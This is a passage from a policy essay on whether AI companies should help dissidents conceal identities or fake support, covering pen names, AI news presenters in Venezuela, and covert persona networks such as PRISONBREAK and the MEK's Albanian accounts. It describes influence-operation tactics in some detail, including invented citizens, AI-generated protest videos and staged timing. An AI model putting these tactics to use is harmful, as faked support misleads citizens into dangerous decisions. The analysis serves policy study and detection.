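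Her argument depends on the methods of the person at the door, not on whether anyone's cause is good. She imagines a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey to find suitable people to give money to. Someone who sees through the pretence may lie to him, because he has put himself in a "morally unprotected position", although she thinks it would be better to tell him that his trick is underhanded. This should worry the activists, because by the same reasoning a good cause would not protect them if they deceived the public, and a reader who found them out could deceive them in return.

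### Lies that people could defend in public

*Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (MacIntyre, 1994) notes that the utilitarian philosopher J. S. Mill thought the rule against lying had a few well-defined classes of exception. Sissela Bok's test of publicity, from *Lying* (1978), is a way to decide which lies belong in them. Under the test, someone considering a lie first looks for a truthful way to achieve the same end. If there is none, they ask whether they could justify the lie openly to reasonable people, including people in the position of those they mean to deceive.

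According to *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. By that definition, an article under an obvious pen name may contain no lie, since it only withholds the author's real name. But the statement "I'm a bus driver and I will strike on Monday" is a lie if the driver doesn't exist.

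Pen names pass the publicity test easily. A newspaper could announce that some of its correspondents use false names to avoid arrest, and the names would still protect them. Readers can accept not knowing who wrote an article. Korsgaard observes that agreeing to remain uninformed "is not the same as agreeing to be deceived". The activists would find it much harder to defend their invented strikers to a factory worker who might lose his job because he believed in them.

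Dissidents may also be able to show truthfully how many people agree with them. *The Deceptive Activist* (Martin, 2017) describes protests in countries including Chile, Argentina and Turkey in which people banged pots and pans at an agreed time, sometimes without leaving their apartments. Participants did not have to give their names, but all of them were real people.

Some activists refuse to deceive even their oppressors. Before the salt march of 1930, Gandhi described his plans in a letter to the British viceroy of India. Martin is less strict and treats honesty as one value among several. He thinks activists could limit themselves to lies that help challenge oppressive systems, but he warns that a lie may prove counterproductive when it is too late to take back.

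### The right to resist in secret

Philosophers have usually defended lawbreaking only when protesters act in public and accept their punishment. Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, notes that this account assumes a nearly just state. Most theorists think disobedience in an illegitimate state needs no special justification. Delmas goes further and argues that people can have a duty to resist injustice even in legitimate states. She bases this duty on justice, fairness, the duty to rescue others and membership of a political community. She thinks people can be right, and even obliged, to break the law covertly, according to NU Political Review's interview with her, *All About Incivility* (2019). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *A Duty to Resist* gives the example of people who secretly helped runaway slaves reach safety.

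Delmas's first example is of people who acted openly. In May 1961 thirteen Freedom Riders, seven black and six white, set out by bus to defy segregation in the American South. Mobs beat them, and by the end of the summer more than three hundred activists were in prison. On 1 November the federal government integrated interstate travel. The riders had television coverage and a national government that could overrule local authorities. Activists in a dictatorship have neither, so it would be unreasonable to demand the same openness from them.

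Still, a right to resist in secret doesn't include a right to deceive everybody. Someone hiding a runaway slave had to deceive the slave-catcher, but did not have to mislead the neighbours about how many people opposed slavery. Delmas is mainly concerned with what people owe to the law. If a dictatorship has no claim to obedience, nobody has a moral duty to respect its ban on pen names. But the factory worker's claim to honest treatment never came from the government, so he keeps it however illegitimate the government is. Fairness and the duty to rescue are also largely duties to other people, and tricking those people into danger would be a strange way to fulfil those duties.

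### The people who read the posts

The main objection to the moral argument is that it permits lies only to the oppressor, while covert influence operations mostly deceive fellow citizens or foreigners. The worker who reads the two hundred posts hasn't jailed anyone, and the activists need his help. Korsgaard writes that anyone who needs another person's contribution "must put the facts before her" and ask for it.

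The best defense of the dissidents' deception is that the government has already distorted what people believe about each other. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 workers at a factory would strike if they thought others would join them. All 600 keep quiet out of fear, so each believes that almost nobody agrees with him. If activists invented 200 strikers, his estimate would move closer to the truth. The activists could say that they were correcting a deception, and that the stricter of Kant's principles was never meant for people living under a dictatorship.

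But suppose that only 30 workers would strike. The invented crowd is then nearly seven times as large as the real one, and the people who trust it may go to prison. The activists can't know which factory they are dealing with, because the workers are too afraid to share their opinions with them or with one another. Even if the activists guess correctly, they are lying to people the government has already deceived, not to the government.

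Inventing supporters probably also fails the Formula of Universal Law, which Korsgaard applies even in the worst circumstances. If every opposition group did it, readers would stop believing in anonymous supporters, including the real ones. Pen names, by contrast, would still work if every endangered writer used one.

The reply is stronger when the public's false belief is a side effect. An artificial presenter who reads true news misleads viewers into thinking the face is real, but the purpose is to keep the police from identifying a reporter, and viewers risk little by believing what they hear. The reply also covers lies told directly to the authorities, such as a false name given to an interrogator. A social media campaign can't deceive only the police, because the public sees the same posts.

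Deceiving foreigners is harder to justify. Exiles may need pen names abroad because the government can still reach their relatives at home. But an exile who invents two hundred compatriots to win support for economic sanctions isn't protecting anyone's identity. She is asking foreigners to make a decision that could hurt people in her country, and giving them false evidence of what those people want.

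Even if a dissident is justified in deceiving people, a company doesn't necessarily have to help. Korsgaard thinks that a person of good character would lie to a murderer looking for his victim, but that someone who told the truth would not share in the murderer's crime. Similarly, an AI company could accept the dissidents' reasons for lying and still decline to write their lies, especially as it generally can't see who will read them.

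### Who counts as a dissident

Whether someone is a dissident depends on how the government treats peaceful opposition, not on what that person would do with power. The word therefore covers an essayist, a violent militia, a sect that wants to outlaw other religions and a party that would run its own dictatorship.

A company can't get a list of acceptable movements from theories of resistance. Delmas takes seriously the suffragettes who smashed shop windows and a French activist convicted of vandalising a McDonald's. She also reports "deep and intractable disagreements" about whether even Western democracies are legitimate, and she leaves that question to others. A company with a general exemption for dissidents would have to settle a similar question for every country where it has users.

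Any judge the company chose would have drawbacks. If its own staff decided, their politics would affect who got help. Its home government might leave allies off any list of repressive states. Human rights groups often know the most, but they campaign for some of the people they would be assessing. UN bodies have a broader mandate, but repressive governments have votes in many of them.

A company could avoid judging movements by considering only the danger to the speaker. It would then help a sectarian preacher who faced prison for a pamphlet to use a pen name, just as it would help a liberal. That is tolerable, since free speech protects unpleasant pamphlets too. Giving him two hundred invented followers would be much worse. The more deception a rule permits, the more the company has to know about the people who will use it, so a broad exemption would require the political judgements that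 companies are least able to make.

### Exemptions, penalties and vetted exceptions

A company that wanted to treat dissidents and states differently could exempt dissidents from its ban on covert influence operations. An exemption responds most directly to the difference in power, but it is open to all the objections. The company would help people deceive the public, it would need a workable definition of a dissident, and propagandists would have a reason to claim they met it.

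The company could instead keep one ban for everyone and punish governments more heavily, as Facebook did with its two tiers of penalties. Nobody would have permission to deceive the factory worker. The company would have to identify governments but not dissidents, and only after it had found a violation. Mistakes would also matter less, because a ministry that passed as a group of exiles would escape the extra penalty but still lose its accounts.

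An AI company could close every account connected to the ministry, name it publicly and end any contracts with it. Closing accounts alone might have little effect on a government that has its own models. The company would also have to rule out contracts that let government customers deceive the public.

A company could treat people in danger more gently under the same ban. For example, its public reports could leave out details that might help the police find someone, such as the district that Anthropic published in the Bangladeshi case. But dissidents would still have no extra permissions. If the common rule forbade pen names, the woman who writes about the prisons would have to sign her article or do without help, even if a ministry would be treated more harshly.

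Another option is to keep the ban but exempt groups that the company has vetted, much as Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for approved security researchers. Each exemption could list the permitted acts and expire after a fixed period. OpenAI's provision for case-by-case exceptions could already allow this. It might be hard to vet a secret group without endangering it, and groups with foreign contacts would have an advantage, as they did when Facebook restored accounts in Tunisia. Vetting can establish that the activists are real and peaceful, but it cannot supply the consent of the people they would deceive. The factory worker would still be wrong about how many people are striking. The moral arguments therefore support an exemption for concealment more than one for faked support.

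The verdicts below rest on three assumptions: the common rule permits pen names but not invented speakers, an exemption for dissidents would not lift separate bans on forgery, and a vetted exception covers only concealment.

| Request | Exempt dissidents | Punish states more heavily | Make exceptions for vetted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true article under a pen name | Accept | Accept, as for any user | Accept without vetting |
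| An artificial presenter who reads true news | Accept without a label | Accept if the video is labelled as artificial | Accept without a label after vetting |
| A spokesperson persona shared by several members | Accept | Refuse, unless the group discloses that the name is shared | Accept after vetting |
| Two hundred invented citizens | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| A forged ministry memo | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

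The exemption differs from the vetted exception in only two ways. It requires no vetting, and it allows the two hundred invented citizens. Someone who prefers it must therefore believe either that dissidents need invented supporters as well as hidden names, or that vetting is too dangerous to ask of them.

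## The case for allowing hidden identity but not faked support

A woman who writes about her country's prisons needs to hide her name from the police, but she doesn't need readers to believe that two hundred other people agree with her. An AI company could therefore let everyone hide who they are, but let nobody fake how many people agree with them, who those people are, or what an institution has said. The same rule would let a colonel who praises the army use a pen name, and it would stop both him and a group of twelve activists from inventing supporters.

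This middle position is close to the milder neutral rule, which also allows pen names. But the milder rule forbids all invented speakers, while the middle position can accept an invented name or face if it doesn't mislead the audience about support by making a message look more popular, more independent or more official than it is.

### Rules that come close

Several online services have roughly similar rules, though for accounts and not for AI models. X's *Authenticity* (2025) doesn't require users to display their real identity. It lets them run up to ten accounts, including pseudonymous ones, if the accounts serve different purposes. They may also coordinate with other people for or against a cause, but they may not use several accounts to boost the same post or use "manufactured identities" to deceive. Cantina, a smaller platform, also permits pseudonyms in its *Misleading Deceptive Conduct*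 but forbids fabricated identities that "manipulate civic or political processes".

Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors settle disputes by discussion, has the clearest version of this rule. Editors may keep a second account for legitimate reasons, but Wikipedia's *Sock puppetry* policy (2018) forbids using it to suggest "more support for a position than actually exists". Its rules apply "per person, not per account". Under the current text, editors with unlinked accounts should avoid using both on the same topic, and innocent intentions are usually no excuse. Under the same rules, the activists could use whatever names kept them safe but would still count as twelve people.

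These services don't present their rules as a way to protect dissidents, and neither of the main defenders of anonymity discussed so far proposed the full rule of allowing hidden identity but not faked support. François came closest. She defended pen names for vulnerable people and described deceptive behaviour as an attempt to make a few people look like many, but she also wanted companies to consider who the actors are. Kaye's report to the UN supports only the part of the rule that allows hidden identity.

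Such a rule needs careful wording. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on personas that mislead people about "origin" could cover even a pen name. X has the same problem, requiring accounts to be "transparent as to their source, identity, and popularity" but telling users a few lines later that they needn't show their real identity. X presumably means that users may omit their identity but may not invent a false one to deceive. A company that adopted the middle position could state this outright, and add that accounts may stay silent about their origin but may not fake evidence of popularity, independence or official backing.

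### What the rule protects

Police who want to arrest an author have to find out who the author is, so hiding that protects the author, whatever cause they support. A company that lets everyone hide their identity doesn't have to decide whether a movement is peaceful or a government is repressive. It also doesn't have to collect names or find an outside group to vouch for anyone.

The rule gives sensible results in most of the earlier cases. It would have let the organisers of the Khaled Said page keep their false names, and Michael Anti keep the name he had published under for a decade. It would have let the Iranian exiles hide who they were, but not pass off artificial presenters as ordinary Iranians or impersonate a real activist. The Emirati front organisation would have broken the rule by copying a real institution, and LKM by making one company look like 70 independent news sites.

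The drawback is that governments could use the same permission. A ministry might publish a weekly column signed "A Friend of the Nation", and the rule would let an AI model help as long as the author didn't claim to have a following or to be independent of the government. A company that found this intolerable could require governments to sign their work. It would then have to identify governments, but still not dissidents. Even without that requirement, the harm seems fairly small, because readers can discount an anonymous column and the ministry could print the same text under its own name. Covert campaigns are useful to a ministry mainly because they make it look as if citizens agree with it, and the rule forbids faking that support.

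### The Venezuelan presenters

In August 2024 a group of Venezuelan news outlets used AI anchors to hide their reporters' identities on video, without pretending that anyone else was speaking. The electoral authority had declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner of the 28 July presidential election without publishing full vote tallies. The opposition released what it said were more than 80% of the tallies, which showed a large win for its candidate, Edmundo González. The protests that followed had led to at least 27 deaths and 2,400 arrests by early September, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) adds that the government restricted the encrypted messaging app Signal, and restricted X for ten days.

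Reporters were in particular danger. CPJ's *In post-election Venezuela, journalist jailings reach record high, media goes underground* (2024) reports that security agents arrested the journalist Ana Carolina Guaita and offered to release her if her mother, who had worked on the opposition campaign, gave herself up. Her mother, who was in hiding, refused. Some outlets had already stopped printing reporters' names, according to Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet*, but leaving out a name doesn't protect a presenter whose face is on the screen.

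On 13 August about a dozen independent outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a series of short news videos led by CONNECTAS, a Colombia-based investigative journalism organisation. Journalists gathered and checked the news, and two AI-generated presenters read it out. They were called La Chama and El Pana, Venezuelan slang for, roughly, "the girl" and "the friend". Carlos Eduardo Huertas, the director of CONNECTAS, told Reuters that the project used AI as the "face" of the news because colleagues who were still out working faced much more risk. The project's name was an ironic nod to Operación Tun Tun ("Operation Knock Knock"), the government's name for its crackdown, according to The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela*.

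The journalists disclosed that their presenters were artificial. In the first video, they told viewers that AI had generated both presenters, that the news was real and came from a dozen independent outlets, and that they were using the disguise because of persecution. According to ISOJ's *Synthetic Media and Journalism* (2025), Huertas showed at a journalism conference that year that the English version included the line "We're not real". A year before Operación Retuit, government-sponsored campaigns had used AI presenters to spread fake news, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024). A ban on artificial presenters would have stopped both Operación Retuit and the government-sponsored campaigns, although only the campaigns set out to mislead viewers.

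The disclosure doesn't seem to have made the reporters any less safe. Viewers learned what kind of organisation was behind the news, and although the police learned that the faces were artificial, this did not help them find anyone. The project didn't exaggerate its size either, since two presenters spoke for what Huertas later counted as 14 digital platforms. The disclosure also did not put people off. By the project's own account, the first video had about 400,000 views in little more than a day. In 2025 Operación Retuit won one of the King of Spain journalism awards, and the jury praised its use of AI to "avoid repression" (The Diplomat in Spain, 2025).

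Nobody knows how many arrests the presenters prevented. They protected people who would otherwise have appeared on camera, but reporters still had to go out and collect the news. Huertas said at the conference that the authorities had detained 25 press workers since mid-2024 and that 12 were still in prison. Reporters were still working without bylines in January 2026, after Maduro had lost power, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *For Venezuelan Journalists, It's Like Maduro Never Left* (2026).

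Other groups may find this method harder to use. Unlike the Venezuelan outlets, the twelve activists have no reputation that viewers can check, so their viewers would know that the face was artificial but not whether to trust the news. People who receive a clip on WhatsApp may also not have seen the video that introduced the presenters, so a careful rule would require a label in every video. More newsrooms will probably face this question, since Aspen Digital's *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists avatars that protect journalists' safety among the products that news organisations are trying out.

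### Shared names, template letters and secret money

La Chama and El Pana were shared spokespeople with almost no biography, but the activists want a persona who has one. Suppose they call her Leila and make her a nurse whose brother died in prison. The name hides twelve people, which the middle position allows. But the brother, who never existed, gives readers a reason to believe her. A company could help with the name and refuse to write the life story.

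The activists probably wouldn't have to disclose that several people write as Leila, because a reader who mistakes twelve people for one underestimates their support. But if one of the twelve also used another pen name to praise Leila's articles, the group would seem to have more independent supporters than it did. That is a small lie of the same kind as the two hundred citizens, and Wikipedia's advice about overlapping accounts is meant to prevent it.

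Template messages come from real people who did not write the words themselves. Suppose a trade union asks its members to send parliament the same paragraph against a censorship law, and 5,000 of them do. The number of letters matches the number of supporters, and anyone who reads two letters will see that the senders coordinated. If the members posted the paragraph on X, some might still get into trouble, because the company allows real people to coordinate but forbids repeated posting of near-identical text, known as "copypasta".

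An AI model could turn the union's paragraph into 5,000 letters, each with its own tone and argument. If each member asked for help expressing a view and approved the result, that would be ordinary writing assistance. If the union generated the whole batch to hide the coordination from parliament, the number of supporters would still be correct, but their opinions would look more independent than they were. The middle position would therefore allow the shared paragraph and the individual help, even if nobody disclosed the coordination, but it would not allow the union to vary the letters to make them look uncoordinated.

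Secret funding is the hardest of these cases. If a foreign foundation secretly pays to print leaflets for a movement whose 5,000 members already agree with one another, it has hidden its identity but has not faked any support. If it secretly pays 5,000 people to march, it may be faking support, because the marchers may not agree with the cause. Most secret funding is probably somewhere in between. It pays organisers, who persuade other people to join, and those people may be sincere.

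As a compromise, the movement could disclose that it takes foreign money but withhold the donor's name, so that readers could allow for the donor's influence. Anthropic's rule against concealed sponsorship might not permit even that. In a country that jails people for accepting foreign grants, the disclosure would also be dangerous because it would confess to a crime, even if the police still had to identify the people responsible. Full secrecy would be safer for the members, but the same permission would let a neighbouring state finance a movement whose members didn't know who was paying. The middle position doesn't clearly settle which rule to adopt. An AI model that helps to edit a leaflet won't have information about who is paying the printer, so a company could enforce any rule on funding only when an investigation turned up evidence.

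### When everybody hides their opinions

A critic could say that allowing hidden identity but not faked support protects the less important of the two. People in a repressive country keep quiet partly because everyone else does, and they may need to see other opponents before they dare to speak. A rule that protects dissidents' anonymity but stops them from exaggerating their small numbers might therefore suit the government quite well.

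The economist Timur Kuran developed the theory behind this objection. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they show in public. Kuran called hiding the private preference behind a different public one "preference falsification", and he used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. In spring 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive.

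In Kuran's model, people who choose a public side weigh its social rewards and punishments against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and let *S* be the share of the population they expect to support the opposition in public. They side with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

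Here F and f are the social benefits of siding with the opposition and the government respectively, and each grows as that side gains supporters. N is the benefit of being true to oneself, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the left side overtakes the right. The more strongly a person favours the opposition, the lower their threshold.

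A slight change in expectations can therefore have a huge effect or none at all. In one of Kuran's illustrations, an expected opposition share below 20% shrinks back to zero, while anything above 20% grows until everybody has changed sides. In another, no jump in expectations, however large, can start a revolution. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) likewise notes that identical triggers can fizzle out or set off a cascade.

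Two imaginary towns of ten people show what this means for the activists. Each person will protest once a certain number of others are protesting:

- **First town:** 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- **Second town:** 0, 4, 4, 5, and six people who will never protest

In both towns the person with a threshold of 0 protests and nobody follows, so an observer sees one protester and can't tell the towns apart. The activists then invent three more protesters in each town, so each crowd appears to be four people.

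In the first town, the people with thresholds of 2, 2, 3 and 4 join in. Five real people are now protesting, but the crowd appears to number eight, so the people with thresholds of 5, 6, 7 and 8 join too, and then the last person does. If the lie comes out now, nobody has a reason to go home, because even the most cautious protester, who needed nine companions, has nine real ones.

In the second town, the two people with thresholds of 4 join in, the crowd appears to be six, and the person with a threshold of 5 follows. No one else joins. Four people are now in the street, and three of them would have stayed at home if they had known the crowd's real size, because each has only three real companions and wanted at least four. Jordan, in *COU 4*, a teaching text on mass uprisings, warns that joining a protest with only a handful of others can get a person killed and may strengthen the government.

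The first town is a serious argument for the activists. Nine people who had been too afraid to protest are now protesting, and they would have stayed home under a rule against invented supporters. Kuran even says that part of a revolutionary leader's work is to spread the belief that almost everyone privately wants change, and that the leader needn't know exactly how many people do. But his main example is Khomeini, who spread this belief largely by organising strikes and demonstrations, which required real participants.

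Kuran's theory also gives a reason to distrust invented crowds, because people may pretend to support the opposition too once it looks likely to win. He notes that many who marched against the Shah had done well under him and stood to lose a great deal under a theocracy. Afterwards the new government imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had demonstrated for the revolution. So although an invented crowd could free people to support a change they want, it could also frighten them into supporting one they don't.

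A truthful method might work better. Suppose everyone in each town sent a trusted organiser an anonymous pledge stating their threshold. In the first town, the organiser could announce that all ten would march if they marched together. In the second, the organiser would learn from the pledges that at most four people would ever turn out. That is too few for three of them, who would stay safely at home. The middle position allows the hidden identity this method needs and protects the honest count it depends on.

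Pledges are difficult to use under a dictatorship, because the organiser would have to make sure that each one came from a different real person, and the police might send false pledges or arrest the organiser. Even so, every invented citizen who is exposed makes a count of pledges harder to believe. *Now out of Never*, which applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, describes how people who hid their opposition "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising. Invented supporters would further mislead a public that already has too little accurate information.

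*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested Kuran's model in computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as rare, so activists who fake popular support should expect to fail more often than not. When they fail, the people they misled may go to prison, while the activists abroad lose some accounts. One successful uprising seems worth several such failures only if the harm to the people misled is ignored.

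### The verdict on the five requests

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A true article under a pen name | Accept | It hides the author and claims no extra supporters |
| An artificial presenter who reads true news | Accept if every video carries a label | The label doesn't expose the reporters, and viewers know the face is not a real person's |
| A spokesperson persona shared by several members | Accept the shared name but refuse the invented biography | One name for twelve people exaggerates nothing, but a made-up life is false evidence |
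| Two hundred invented citizens | Refuse | Twelve people would look like two hundred |
| A forged ministry memo | Refuse | It fakes what an institution said |

The colonel and the ministry would get the same five answers as the activists. The activists couldn't use the unlabelled presenter or the story of Leila's dead brother, as they could under a vetted exception, but they wouldn't have to prove to anyone who they were. They would also have to call their strike with twelve voices, or find more people willing to support it under pen names of their own.

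## Whether dissidents can be told apart from states posing as them

Unlike a single rule or the middle position, an exemption for dissidents works only if the company granting it can tell them from governments that imitate them. The choice between the positions therefore depends partly on how well anyone can make that distinction. Most of the evidence concerns Iran. Exiled opponents of its government have run networks of fake personas, and a foreign government that also wants the regime to fall has very probably done the same.

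### The PRISONBREAK network

In 2025 more than fifty accounts on X were posing as ordinary Iranians and urging Iranians to revolt. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) concluded that the accounts did not belong to real individuals and that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, conducted the study after a team at Clemson University spotted the first 37 accounts. It named the network PRISONBREAK for the network's actions on 23 June 2025.

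That day, near the end of a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. One of the accounts mentioned the attack at 11:52. At 12:05, apparently while the bombing was still going on, another posted a video of an explosion at the prison entrance. The video was AI-generated, but several international news outlets republished it as real. The earliest genuine footage of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X was posted at 12:06.

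From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners, and assured them that the area was safe. Most of these posts reached almost nobody, but one with a second, professionally edited video had 46,000 views. The call failed, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon, so anyone who believed the fake residents might have run into them.

The network had been promoting unrest since the war began. On 13 June it posted at least nine images and videos of supposed unrest, and two days later it told followers to withdraw their money from cash machines. It then joined a real form of protest, in which Iranians shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at night. Several accounts posted recordings they said came from their own neighbourhoods, but other users had published them days earlier. The network also made up reports from BBC Persian,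 which confirmed it had never published them.

In August the accounts shared a video in which AI-generated likenesses of three Iranian singers performed a protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution. All three live in Iran and have spent time in prison for supporting the protests of 2022–23. One of them, Toomaj Salehi, had been sentenced to death, but the sentence was overturned. The operators attributed a call for an uprising to real dissidents, whom the government could easily punish for it.

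### How strong the attribution is

Fittarelli and colleagues had high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, but wrote that they could not conclusively determine who ran it. They checked ten pieces of evidence against three hypotheses, and rated the likelihood that Israel was responsible as high, the United States as medium-high and some other government as low.

All ten pieces of evidence fit the Israeli hypothesis. The table counts only one against the American hypothesis, which is the network's resemblance to other campaigns that investigators had traced to Israel. It marks three as fitting the American hypothesis and six as neutral. Those six include the network's working hours, its promotion of a pro-Israel account and a repost by Israel's foreign minister, though the text describes all three as inconsistent with American responsibility.

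The timing of the Evin video is the best evidence of a link to Israel. It appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge could have prepared it so quickly, though they conceded that a professional team might conceivably have done so. That possibility will become harder to dismiss as AI video tools get faster. The foreign minister's repost, about an hour after the original, is weaker evidence because the video had fooled journalists and may have fooled him too.

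The researchers did not test whether an exiled opposition group ran the network. Much of their evidence would also fit such a group. Exiles write fluent Persian, can use AI tools and may well call for an uprising. A group with paid staff would post during working hours, and some opponents of the Iranian government are friendly to Israel. Advance knowledge of an air raid is much harder to explain, unless somebody in Israel told the exiles about it. If the network had posted the same material in a month without air raids, outsiders would have had far less reason to suspect a state.

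Later reporting makes an Israeli role somewhat more plausible. *Mossad's secret war* (2026), published in May by the Indian magazine The Week, reports a former senior official's claim that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up a unit in 2021 to turn Iranians against their government. The unit used fake accounts and, more recently, invented influencers. News Times' *Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations* (2026) gives a similar account, though the two articles credit different Israeli newspapers. Neither connects the unit to PRISONBREAK.

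### Persian speakers on an Israeli payroll

The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker investigated a separate campaign that promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. According to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025), a private entity with Israeli government support paid for it. The Israel-based operation recruited native Persian speakers, who ran fake accounts on X and Instagram and wrote messages with AI tools. Some of the people involved felt pressured to also promote an Israeli minister, Gila Gamliel. Dawn does not report that Pahlavi helped run the campaign.

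The two campaigns overlapped, since some PRISONBREAK accounts used a hashtag that called Pahlavi king, and press reports have tended to treat them as one. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* (2025) describes the fifty or so accounts from Citizen Lab's study as the work of the private contractor. The evidence for that is weak. Haaretz and TheMarker had sources with direct knowledge of the Pahlavi campaign, but Citizen Lab could only observe from outside and did not name an operator.

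The Pahlavi campaign also suggests that a user could be both a dissident and a state's employee. One of its recruits could be an exile who sincerely wants the monarchy back and would go to prison in Iran for saying so. She might ask an AI model for help and describe herself as a persecuted monarchist, without mentioning who was paying her or that the "citizens" she was writing as did not exist. Everything she said might be true, and a reviewer who checked her life story would approve her.

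An account's later behaviour can reveal what a review missed. In October 2026 Haaretz reported that some accounts from the two networks had turned to Israeli politics. An analysis of about 1,600 accounts that had promoted Pahlavi the year before found that 185 (12%) had engaged with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's accounts since the Israeli election period began in July, according to Palestine News Network's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026). Engagement alone proves little, since a real Iranian monarchist might admire Netanyahu. But Instagram accounts that had posted as Iranian supporters of Pahlavi also began to comment in Hebrew, including "Only Likud, only Bibi", which is more suspicious. A company that relied on such slips, however, would have been helping the operators for a year or more before it noticed.

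### Real opposition groups with invented supporters

In March 2021 Facebook removed 128 accounts, 41 Pages, 21 groups and 146 Instagram accounts run from Albania. Facebook's *March 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) links them to the MEK, the exiled Iranian movement that Anthropic later found using Claude. According to the Albanian news site Exit, Facebook said the network appeared to be a "tightly organized troll farm". Tirana Times' *Facebook Removes 300 Accounts tied to Iranian exile group MEK in Albania* (2021) adds that the network seemed to operate from a single location and that Facebook found three clusters of activity. About 121,000 accounts followed the network, but Facebook thought it had little success in building a real audience.

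The operators had combined genuine accounts with fake ones. According to the Albanian site Argumentum, they posted about the MEK and commented on other people's posts, including those of international news organisations. PRISONBREAK similarly tagged BBC Persian and other broadcasters in its videos. The operators of both networks wanted the Islamic Republic gone and tried to make that view look more popular among their target audience than their own numbers justified. But the first network belonged to a movement whose members the Iranian government would imprison, while PRISONBREAK probably belonged to a government at war with Iran.

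Other people have also posed as MEK supporters. In September 2021, six months after the Albanian removals, Facebook reported a network from Iran with 93 accounts, 194 Instagram accounts, and some Pages and groups. Some of the network's fake users pretended to support the MEK, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iranian politics. So within one year Facebook removed fake supporters created by the MEK itself and others created by somebody in Iran. A reviewer who saw only the posts would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

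The network around The BL, an online news outlet, is a weaker example of a dissident operation. Facebook removed it in December 2019 and, in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (2019), traced it to Epoch Media Group, an American media organisation, and to people in Vietnam who worked for it. Epoch has ties to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes. The network had 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, according to Inquirer's *Facebook blocks group spreading pro-Trump posts*, and some of its fake American profiles had AI-generated faces. Epoch denied any connection to The BL, saying in a statement quoted in The Hill's *Facebook, Twitter remove accounts tied to inauthentic pro-Trump network* that a former employee had founded the outlet and that its hiring of other former employees did not prove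 a link.

Even if Facebook was right about who was responsible, persecution in China doesn't explain why the accounts were disguised. They mostly posted about American politics, including the impeachment of President Trump, and people in the United States don't risk prison by opposing an impeachment. A later network had a stronger case for hiding who ran it. In August 2020, Facebook removed 303 accounts and 181 Pages that it linked to Truthmedia, an outlet whose audiences included Chinese speakers and people in Vietnam. Snopes (2020) describes Truthmedia as a supplier of fake personas to The BL and The Epoch Times. Some of the people behind it may well have had reason to fear a government, but that would not explain why a company needed to supply the personas.

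### Whether the removals were right

The positions agree about most of these networks.

| Network | One rule for everyone | Exemption for dissidents | Hidden identity but not faked support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Remove | Remove, if the company can establish that a state ran it | Remove |
| The MEK's network in Albania | Remove | Leave up, if the MEK qualifies | Remove the invented supporters |
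| The BL's network | Remove | Remove, since the operators were not hiding from persecution | Remove |

Under the middle position, the operators' identity hardly matters. Alberto Fittarelli, who led the PRISONBREAK research, said its operators were "trying to fake grassroots support", in an interview summarised by Citizen Lab. That description also fits the other two networks. A supporter of the middle position could still object to how Facebook treated the Albanian network, because MEK members who posted under pen names or from their own accounts had not necessarily faked anything, and those accounts could have stayed.

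Facebook's *February 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) also classed the Albanian network as foreign interference, which carried the heavier of the company's two tiers of penalties. People who want heavier penalties for states should find it perverse that the exiles were treated like a government, and would support removing the network but want the milder penalty. A vetted exception that covered only concealment wouldn't have protected the fake accounts either.

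Only a full exemption would clearly have protected the Albanian network, but Facebook would have found it difficult to apply. The MEK once took up arms against Tehran, and Iran blames it for thousands of deaths and calls it a terrorist organisation, as the Kurdish outlet Rudaw notes. Facebook would have had to decide whether that history disqualified the movement and whether Iran's account of it was reliable. It would also have had to be confident that the MEK really ran the accounts, and the network of false MEK supporters shows that it could not assume this.

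### What behaviour can reveal

Investigators look for accounts that behave alike in ways that strangers' accounts wouldn't. The signs in PRISONBREAK were convincing evidence that one team ran it, but people in danger could also produce most of them.

| What Citizen Lab found | What it suggests | Why real dissidents might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Activity rose around 9:30 a.m. and fell after 6:30 p.m., Tehran time | Paid staff with office hours | An exile group may employ staff |
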